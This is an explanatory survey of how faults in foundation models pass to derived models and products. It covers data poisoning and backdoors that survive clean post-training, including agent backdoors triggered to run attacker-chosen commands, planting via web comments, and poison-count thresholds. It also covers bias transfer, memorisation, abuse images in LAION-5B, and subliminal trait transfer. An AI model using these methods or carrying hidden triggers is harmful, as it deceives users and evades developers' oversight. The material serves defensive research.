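# Inherited Weaknesses in Foundation Models and Why Generative AI Safety Research Trails Deployment

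## From one pretrained model to many products

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once, at great cost, on a broad body of data, and many other people then adapt to their own tasks. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey by more than a hundred people at Stanford University. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and whatever is built on it depends on how sound it is.

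When a pretrained model has a fault, a product built on it may have the same fault, even if the product's developers were careful and have never heard of the problem. A fault passed down this way is an inherited weakness. To follow the evidence on how often this happens, readers need to know how a model gets from a data centre to, say, a bank's help desk.

### How a model becomes a product

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer gathers an enormous amount of general data, much of it from the web. In the simplest version of the training, a program hides a word in a sentence, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the right word slightly more likely next time. The hidden word is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text, which is why developers can use so much of it. GPT-3, the OpenAI language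 model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The model's abilities and faults both come from this training, and nobody writes the abilities into the parameters by hand.

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well respond with three more, since the web is full of lists of questions. The developer therefore gives it further training, called post-training, on a much smaller collection of example answers and human judgements until it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

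The developer then releases the model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an interface, where customers send in text and get text back. Or it can publish the weights as a file that anyone may download, run and alter. The developer is upstream, and anyone who builds on the model is downstream.

Downstream developers can change a released model's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as a company's old support tickets. An adapter does a similar job with less compute, because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra ones. Developers can also merge several models by combining their weights, or compress a model by storing each weight less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. Each method produces a derived model, and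 the model it came from is its base model.

The remaining steps do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's input. With retrieval, the application looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use information such as last week's price list. Agent tools let the model's output trigger actions, such as sending an email or running code.

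Large companies sometimes run the whole sequence themselves, but the costs encourage a division of labour. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, divide these costs into a large fixed cost for training, an extra cost for each fine-tuned version, and a low cost of running the model afterwards. For GPT-3, Bommasani and colleagues cite an outside estimate of more than $4.6 million for training alone, and research and development came to several times that. Few organisations can afford this, and none wants to pay twice for the same thing, so a few tend to build the models and many others adapt them.

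### Who controls and who can inspect

The upstream developer decides what goes into pretraining and post-training, and in what form to release the model. The downstream developer then chooses the fine-tuning data, writes the system prompt, and decides which documents and tools to connect.

How much downstream developers can see of a model depends on how they access it. A customer using an interface sees inputs, outputs and whatever documentation the provider publishes, but not the weights or training data. Someone who downloads the weights can also run any test as often as needed, look at the model's internal activity and compare versions. But the weights are a few billion numbers that can't be read like source code, and the data that produced them is usually missing. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full data recipe.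 There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that Mozilla describes as having released its weights, data and training code together, but developers generally have no way to check whether a bad document was in the pretraining set.

Documentation is the substitute for the data. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, asks uploaders to attach a "model card" describing the model's limitations and biases. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021 that few uploaders filled these cards out.

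A developer who finds a fault in an adapted model also has no automatic way to tell the makers of the base model, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out. A single report proves little, because the fault might come from that developer's own fine-tuning data. If twenty unrelated developers report the same fault, the base model is the likely cause, but someone has to collect the reports to notice the pattern.

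Even a complete examination of the model would leave part of the product unexamined. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the path from data collection to maintenance into eight stages and finds typical weaknesses at each, from private data in the training text to tools with more privileges than they need. Several of these weaknesses arise long after the weights are fixed. For instance, a retrieval system can show users documents they have no right to see, even if the model behaves well.

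### The size of the ecosystem

In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models. Users opened about 2 million new repositories, including datasets and small applications, in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn survey. By September, software agents were opening about one in seven new repositories.

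As of July, 85.6% of the 3 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which draws on the summer edition of the same survey. Lambert and Brand (2026) treat about 1,500 mainline models as the foundation of the open ecosystem. These models matter most for inheritance because most of the others descend from them.

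Qwen, a series of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. The autumn survey counted more than 170,000 models derived from it, while Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, was over 300,000. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 under its narrower definition and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. None of these figures covers products that use a model through a company's interface, because no public website records them.

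The model behind a product can come from another country and pass through several developers. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. The third-largest source of derivatives, according to the summer survey as quoted by Constellation Research, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other people's models in compressed or ready-to-tune form. A product built on one of those copies is already two steps from the original. Copies can also differ from the original in behaviour. In October, Hugging Face's list of trending models included DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a compressed version from another group, and two versions labelled as having had their refusals removed.

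### The Stanford argument

Bommasani and colleagues expect adapted models to inherit faults from the model they are built on, and their argument rests on two properties, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a model's behaviour comes from training rather than explicit design, so even its makers cannot list its faults in advance. Homogenization means that more and more applications rely on the same methods and, in the end, on the same model. By 2021, nearly all of the best language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of models, such as Google's BERT.

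Homogenization has a large benefit, which the paper calls leverage. Improving the base model can improve every application built on it at once. Defects spread the same way, which the paper compares to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many makes of car. Combined with emergence, homogenization leaves a great many products dependent on a model whose faults nobody has catalogued.

According to the abstract of "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models", the base model's defects are "inherited by all the adapted models downstream", but the chapter on ethics qualifies this claim. It calls for more research on how far shared training data makes adapted models fail in the same way, and allows that developers can remove inherited behaviour by applying constraints during adaptation. "Homogenization is not inevitable," it says, citing work in which dialogue systems scored differently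 on measures of social bias depending on the demographic persona they had adopted. Elsewhere, the paper adds that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if the application around it takes proper precautions.

The ethics chapter has the better version, because a single adaptation that removes a single defect refutes the claim about "all." The weaker claim that survives is that a fault in the base model tends to persist unless adaptation removes it. This is still worrying, since the people adapting the model usually cannot see the training data and may not know there is anything to remove. But it leaves open the most important practical question, which is how often ordinary fine-tuning removes a fault by accident and how often removal takes deliberate work. Bommasani and colleagues offered reasons and examples but no measurements of their own. Measurements came later, including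 some of how often products with a common base fail together.

### A test for inheritance

Measuring inheritance requires a definition that some faults can fail to meet. A fault in a product built on a base model may have come from the fine-tuning data, so finding the fault in the product does not show that it was inherited.

To find out how adaptation changed a model's faults, researchers can run the same test on the base model and the derived model and compare the results input by input. A fault is inherited if both models have it, removed if only the base model has it, and introduced if only the derived model has it. If both have it but it is more severe in the derived model, adaptation has made it worse.

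A hypothetical pharmacy chain downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on past customer enquiries. It then asks the original and fine-tuned models the same 100 questions about medicines, and a pharmacist marks each answer as right, wrong or dangerous.

| Base model | Derived model | Questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 | No fault |
| Faulty | Faulty, no more severe | 12 | Inherited |
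| Wrong | Dangerous | 5 | Made worse |
| Faulty | Right | 8 | Removed |
| Right | Faulty | 7 | Introduced |

Fine-tuning repaired eight answers, broke seven others, and turned five merely wrong answers into dangerous ones. The total number of failures barely changed, from 12 + 5 + 8 = 25 questions for the base model to 12 + 5 + 7 = 24 for the derived model. For a pharmacy, the most important row in the table is the five answers that became dangerous, which an error rate does not distinguish from other wrong answers.

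The table yields two percentages that are easy to confuse. Of the base model's 25 faults, 17 (68%) are still present after fine-tuning. Those 17 make up 71% of the derived model's 24 faults, which is roughly the largest share that could be removed if the upstream developer repaired the base model and the fine-tuning were then repeated. The other seven faults arose later in the chain.

An overlap of 17 is far above chance, since two models that failed independently would both fail on about 25 × 24 / 100 = 6 questions. But the overlap does not by itself show that the faults came from the base model. Some questions are hard, and any model might get them wrong. Models can also learn the same error from the same data, even if neither descends from the other. For example, Bommasani and colleagues describe image classifiers that learned to recognise cows partly by the green grass behind them after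 training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Suppose a third, unrelated model also fails on 24 questions, 11 of which are among the base model's 25. Then much of the overlap is unrelated to descent, and only the difference between 17 and 11 points to the common base. Customers get 17 bad answers either way, but the chain can use the comparison to judge whether switching to a different base model would be likely to help.

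Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single wrong answer may be due to chance. It is better to ask each question several times and to decide in advance how many failures count as a fault. The test also requires access to both models. Anyone can run it on models with open weights, but customers who reach a model through an interface can test only the versions the provider offers, which seldom include the model as it was before post-training. The test also misses any fault that the 100 questions about medicines don't trigger. For example, if someone has planted a behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase, both models can pass every question and still have it.

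The same comparison works for a finished product, but a fault removed from the product may remain in the weights. If a filter catches the dangerous answers, the fault will come back for the next developer who uses the same weights without the filter. A product can also make a fault worse without any change to the weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Anyone reporting a verdict therefore has to state which two things they compared.

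We can use the test to answer the first question about these family trees: which weaknesses do derived models and products inherit, and which are lost or added along the way? The second question is why developers release so much before anyone understands its weaknesses. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that widespread deployment of foundation models was impending even though the field lacked a clear understanding of how they work and when they fail, and that deployment has since happened.

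## Poisoned training data that survives later training

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish there can try to influence a model. Data poisoning means planting documents in the training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

A downstream developer usually has neither the training data nor the trigger, so the main hope is that later training on clean data happens to remove the behaviour. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2024, always with poison they planted themselves, and their results range from almost complete removal to almost none.

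### From a web page into the training set

One way to poison training data is to edit Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, so a malicious edit that is live when they take a snapshot stays in it even if volunteers revert the edit soon after. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in earlier work that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) combined that figure with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open research model. They concluded that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone.

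The general web is a much larger target, and many of its pages let strangers post text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. They worked on saved pages and posted nothing on real sites.

Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers start from, 3.4% carried comments. The researchers replaced those comments with planted text of about 37 words and ran the software that converts web pages to plain text, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages. Planted comments would therefore survive on about one page in 750 (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues did the same analysis for advertisements and found that text could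 not be planted this way, because the text of ads never appears in the plain text that crawlers collect.

The estimate that an attacker could poison one page in 750 is probably too high, because it counts every page with comments as open to new ones, and some sites block bots. A comment is also a small part of its page, so an attacker who poisoned 0.13% of the pages would poison far less than 0.13% of the text. This difference matters because some experiments measure the amount of poison as a share of text and others as a number of documents.

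### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

If the examples used in later training never contain the trigger, the model never shows the planted behaviour during that training, so there is no error to correct. The behaviour can still fade as a side effect, because the same weights serve many purposes and changing them for a new task disrupts what the model learned earlier, but developers cannot rely on this.

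Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting downstream developer would. In the largest model, a simple backdoor went from working on 46% of triggered inputs to none. A backdoor they had designed to persist still worked on 100%, even after further fine-tuning on code and mathematics.

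The durable backdoor did weaken, to 67%, when that further fine-tuning included no examples from the model's original task. Developers often mix in such examples to preserve a model's existing abilities, but here they also preserved the backdoor.

### How much poison an attack needs

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Poisoned documents supplied 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example answers and then on preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better.

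The researchers tested four attacks, each in its own set of models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and biased the model's opinions for every user, for instance towards one brand of printer.

Three of the four poisoning attacks survived post-training. The trigger made up to 100% of responses gibberish, but without it the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. The biased opinions also persisted, and poisoned models above 1 billion parameters revealed more of their instructions than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. With the trigger present, those models were no less safe than clean ones, but their answers were often incoherent, so post-training had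 not returned them to normal.

In a training set of a trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is a billion tokens of poison. The gibberish attack still worked at a hundredth of that share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gave the larger models proportionally more data, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, but 250 were enough. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. A bigger training set therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, at least against this attack.

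Graf and colleagues used the figure of 250 to estimate what an attack through comments would take. If one attempt in 750 succeeds, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. I would treat that number as a lower bound.

The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment is about 50 tokens. Neither study tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters. If the amount of text matters, about 8,400 comments would have to get through, which would take more than six million attempts.

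### What is left after post-training

The 250-document result also comes from models that had not yet gone through post-training. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training on models with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. Training on German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the researchers had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. This was an easy case because the examples taught the model not to answer in German, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

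Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and turned them into agents that write commands for a computer to run. Post-training had three stages, all without poison: training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check. They counted the attack as successful if the agent produced a command the attacker had chosen.

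The researchers compared triggers that occur naturally in a user's request with a rare string that an attacker has to insert into something the agent reads. The table shows success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, one try | Natural trigger, within 32 tries | Inserted trigger, one try | Inserted trigger, within 32 tries |
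|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Post-training barely changed the backdoor in the largest model. With the natural trigger, its success rate within 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

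Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so their 92.7% figure can make a weak backdoor look strong. If an agent produced the command on 8% of tries, and the tries were independent, the chance of 32 failures in a row would be 0.92³² ≈ 0.07, giving a success rate of about 93%.

The backdoor was much stronger than that, with a measured success rate of 50.9% on a single try. But if every prompt had a 50.9% chance per try, 32 tries would almost never all fail, and they did on 7.3% of prompts. Some prompts must therefore set off the backdoor very often and others hardly ever. The 32-try figure is a fair measure of the danger from an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, while the single-try figure is better for comparing studies.

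Smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. Hu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the inserted trigger and only 0.0005% poison. Out of 100 billion training tokens, that is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. After post-training, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries, or 0.07% of single tries. These exact figures are unreliable because they come from one training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at all three model sizes. The often-quoted figure of 250 documents is the amount needed to make a model produce gibberish before post-training, and other attacks can require much more.

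### Switched off or erased

Attackers can also poison post-training data, some of which comes from outside contractors and public collections. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the example answers that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero in all four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

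Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, so a developer who stopped at that stage would wrongly think it was gone. The researchers then poisoned the preference data as well. In preference training that uses a separate reward model to score answers, poisoned preferences alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the pairs altered. Combined with the earlier poison, they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, so some effect of the earlier poison must have remained.

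Another of their experiments limits that conclusion. When they put a round of clean preference training between the two poisoned stages, the later poison could no longer revive the backdoor. So "deactivated" backdoors can differ in how easily they are revived, and enough clean training of the right kind may nearly erase one.

### Why the results disagree

The stage at which an attacker plants a backdoor only partly explains whether it survives later training. In the best-known early result, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models. Zhang and colleagues objected that this method used a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, which few real attackers could arrange. Sanderson and colleagues also planted their backdoor after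 pretraining, but it faded.

Whether post-training works against the planted behaviour seems to matter more. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and in Zhang's and Sanderson's experiments, the backdoors that faded under it made the model comply. The German backdoor faded under training against German. Ordinary post-training barely addresses gibberish after a strange string or a preference for one printer, and those backdoors survived. *Sleeper Agents* is an exception, and the work of Hu and colleagues, whose post-training included tens of thousands of clean command-line examples, may be another.

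What the poison teaches may account for the second exception. Hu and colleagues compared poison that taught the model a pattern of response with poison that taught it a false claim. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the response pattern worked on 3.2% of prompts within 32 tries after post-training, against 92.7% for the false claim. They argue that clean examples overwrite the response pattern but never contradict the false claim, which can still affect what the model does. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the models' internal activity to check it.

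The studies disagree about whether larger models keep more of the poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over another in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the attack that extracts instructions. The studies used different planted behaviours, post-training and ranges of model size, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence for a prediction about models many times larger.

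"Survived" can also describe effects of very different sizes. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with a clean model, so both a small shift in opinions and a backdoor that works nearly every time qualify.

### Filtering the data and inspecting the model

Upstream developers can filter the data before training, which forces an attacker to plant more documents. If 250 documents have to get through and a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker must plant 2,500. But common filters look for junk, and good poison reads like ordinary prose. In the comment experiment, 5.5% of pages with planted text passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They also tested having a language model rewrite documents before training, as some developers do. Rewriting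 removed the cruder kinds of poison but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims. They suggest stripping comments out of pages, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

Someone who has only a model's finished weights must look for a backdoor in them. The largest effort to develop methods for this was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The other searches for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It did better in the programme's competitions but takes much more computing. Language models accept so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues call traditional detection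 methods infeasible for them. Models also pick up accidental triggers from quirks in clean data, so finding a trigger does not prove that anyone attacked the model.

Developers can also screen inputs while the model is running. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught.

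Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one, and Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, offer a partial remedy. They planted several backdoors in each of six models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. This often suppressed untargeted backdoors too, while the same amount of clean training without any trigger did not. A developer could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it, in the hope of also removing an unknown one. But backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence mostly survived this training. The attack by Hu and colleagues also relies on a fixed output, so it might survive as well, though nobody has reported testing this.

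For agents, Hu and colleagues trust action checks more than data cleaning. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, and the surrounding software can run commands in an isolated environment, allow only approved ones, or require a person to confirm risky ones. Each downstream developer has to build these checks separately.

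## Bias, memorised text and traits passed on through training data

Training data can be bad without anyone attacking it. Web text is full of mistakes, stereotypes, duplicates and private information, and a model can learn from all of it. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, argue that such faults reach the tasks people later adapt the model to. They define "catastrophic inheritance" (CI) as

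CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

Here f is what pretraining produces from the upstream data D_up, the model M and the training method A_up. The function g is the harm that results after a downstream developer adapts that model with data D_down and method A_down. This is more a list of factors than a theory, because Chen and colleagues say that nobody knows the form of g. But the downstream developer chooses two of the five factors, so bad pretraining data alone does not determine the harm.

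Some of the best evidence in the paper concerns wrong labels in pretraining data. A small share of wrong labels can improve an adapted model's results on test data that resemble its fine-tuning data, but it always worsens results on data that look different. When more than 10% of the labels are wrong, results on both kinds of data get worse. A developer who tests only on familiar data might therefore see an improvement and miss the worse results elsewhere. Chen and colleagues warn more generally that fine-tuning may hide the effects of bad data without removing them.

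Uneven coverage in a model's training data also affects systems built on that model. CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, is a component of many chatbots and image generators. Its developers collected at most 20,000 pictures for each of 500,000 visual concepts so that common concepts would not dominate the data. Many concepts still had far fewer pictures, and systems built on CLIP often fail to recognise or draw them.

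Other examples in the paper are weaker. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked an AI tool for a more professional headshot and got one with lighter skin and blue eyes. Without a comparison with the base model, any part of the product could have caused this fault. In another case, a model lost its safety training after fine-tuning on ten examples, but adaptation introduced that fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their cases come from small, tidy datasets.

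### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, compiled by the nonprofit LAION. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B (*Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

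The researchers used software to compute a fingerprint of each image and compare it with databases of known abuse material, without looking at the images themselves. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) put the count at more than 1,000 and pointed out that the researchers had checked only part of the dataset. The true number is probably higher, both for that reason and because the method misses any image that is not already in a database.

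The images' effect on the models is less certain. Chen and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion memorised such material and later generated it. The Stanford group said only that the images were "likely influencing" the ability of AI tools to produce harmful output, as Fortune (2023) reported. This weaker claim is better supported, because an image generator might produce abusive images without having trained on any, by combining what it learned from legal pictures of children and of adults. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models trained with and without the illegal images. Finding the images in the dataset shows that the models were exposed to them, but not that this exposure gave them the ability to produce abusive images.

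The researchers reported the web addresses to child-protection organisations so that the hosts could delete the images. LAION took its datasets down and said it would make sure they were safe before republishing them. The Stanford group recommended that anyone collecting a new dataset check it against the lists of known material.

None of this could affect copies that people had already made. LAION distributed links to the pictures. David Thiel, the report's author, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set "absolutely" had illegal material unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Deleting data also doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained. Developers can retrain from scratch, at great cost, or try to make the model "unlearn" the content, but Chen and colleagues cite image generators that still produced unsafe pictures after unlearning.

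### Whether social bias carries over

Social bias is a better test of inheritance because researchers can change it in the base model and see the effect after adaptation. The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining turn into harmful behaviour in the tasks it is fine-tuned for.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reduced the bias in pretrained models before fine-tuning them on two text-classification tasks. This did little to stop the finished classifiers from discriminating. Biases in the fine-tuning dataset explained the differences between groups better than biases in the pretrained models did. Pretraining still mattered, though. Changing how often certain words occur together in the fine-tuning dataset, a simple way to clean it, did not work with a pretrained model either. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), three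 model-risk specialists at the bank Wells Fargo, took a stronger position in the title of their paper, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*.

In image models, by contrast, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a pretrained model's biases can persist after adaptation even when the new dataset has been deliberately debiased. They saw bias transfer both in artificial set-ups and with standard pretraining data such as ImageNet. *Overcoming Bias in Pretrained Models by Manipulating the Finetuning Dataset* confirms that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but reports that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with almost no loss in performance.

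The two image results may be compatible. A model doesn't learn the bias from a debiased dataset, but the dataset may not counteract it either. A developer who knows about a particular bias can choose examples that do. The remedy would then depend on knowing what to look for, as it did with the German backdoor in the previous section.

Most of this work predates the way many developers now build products, which is to write a prompt for a general model without fine-tuning it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* tested the hypothesis on generative models, including Mistral and Falcon, and found that bias in the pretrained model did matter when the model was adapted by prompting. This is to be expected, because fine-tuning for a narrow classification task can overwrite much of what a model does on that task, while a prompt leaves the weights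 unchanged. Steed and colleagues' result therefore offers little reassurance about a chatbot built by prompting someone else's model.

Chen and colleagues cite a large study in which image generators amplified biases in their pretraining data.

### Memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word. To test for this, researchers take a document from the training set, give the model the opening, and compare the continuation with the original. A match of 50 tokens is hard to explain in any other way. Even if a model that had never seen the passage could guess each token correctly half the time, it would get all 50 right with a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. (Researchers have to leave out text that anyone could continue, such as a list of consecutive numbers.)

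The share of passages that a model completes is a minimum estimate of how much it has memorised, since it might complete more of them if given different openings. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Chen and colleagues link duplicated training data to privacy risks and cite studies in which models trained on filtered and deduplicated data also generalised better.

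Post-training does not reliably erase memorised text. Chen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Milad Nasr and others that extracted memorised private information from models already in public use, which have normally been through post-training. Fine-tuning can leave memorised text in place for the same reason it can leave backdoors in place, because the fine-tuning data may not include the text that triggers them. A company's support tickets, for example, are unlikely to include the opening of a stranger's medical record, so fine-tuning on them would probably not correct a model that completes the record.

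If the base model's weights are open, a developer can look for inherited leaks by prompting the base model and the derived model with the openings of passages from the pretraining text, but few developers have examples of that text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller models or to produce training data cheaply. Distillation seems easy to do safely because developers can read the teacher's outputs and remove anything objectionable before training the student.

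Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that filtering training data may not stop one model from passing its traits to another. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers alone. When the researchers asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" much more often than before. The effect also occurred with computer code and written-out reasoning. In one experiment, a student became misaligned after training on a misaligned model's reasoning, although the researchers had used another model to filter out suspicious samples.

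Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal even if the teacher had no bias, so the experiment needs a control. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction. The internal activity of these students barely moved in the direction associated with the trait, while that of students trained by biased teachers moved steadily in that direction.

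A little mathematics makes the result less mysterious. Call the request p, the teacher's list of numbers r and the owl instruction s. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes, start from the quantity

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

which is how much likelier the instruction makes that list. Averaged over the lists the teacher writes, it must be positive if the instruction changes the teacher's numbers at all. Training the student on these lists therefore makes it behave slightly more like a model with the instruction. If the same internal change that favours those lists also favours the word "owl", the student drifts towards owls.

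Each list pushes the student only slightly towards owls, and a person reading it would see no sign of this, but the pushes add up because they all point the same way. If each list pushes the student 1 unit towards owls and 50 units in a random direction, then after 10,000 lists the pushes towards owls total 10,000 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 50 × √10,000 = 5,000 units.

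Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the instruction causes in the teacher's internal activity, which they call a steering vector. When they removed that shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to an untrained model did not change its preferences, and students did not acquire a preference for those animals either.

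### Whether teacher and student must share a base

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait generally passed only between models with the same base. They saw some transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but none between model families. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves it toward the other under certain conditions. A model with different weights may not link particular numbers with owls.

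Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They trained thousands of students on number lists, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
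|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

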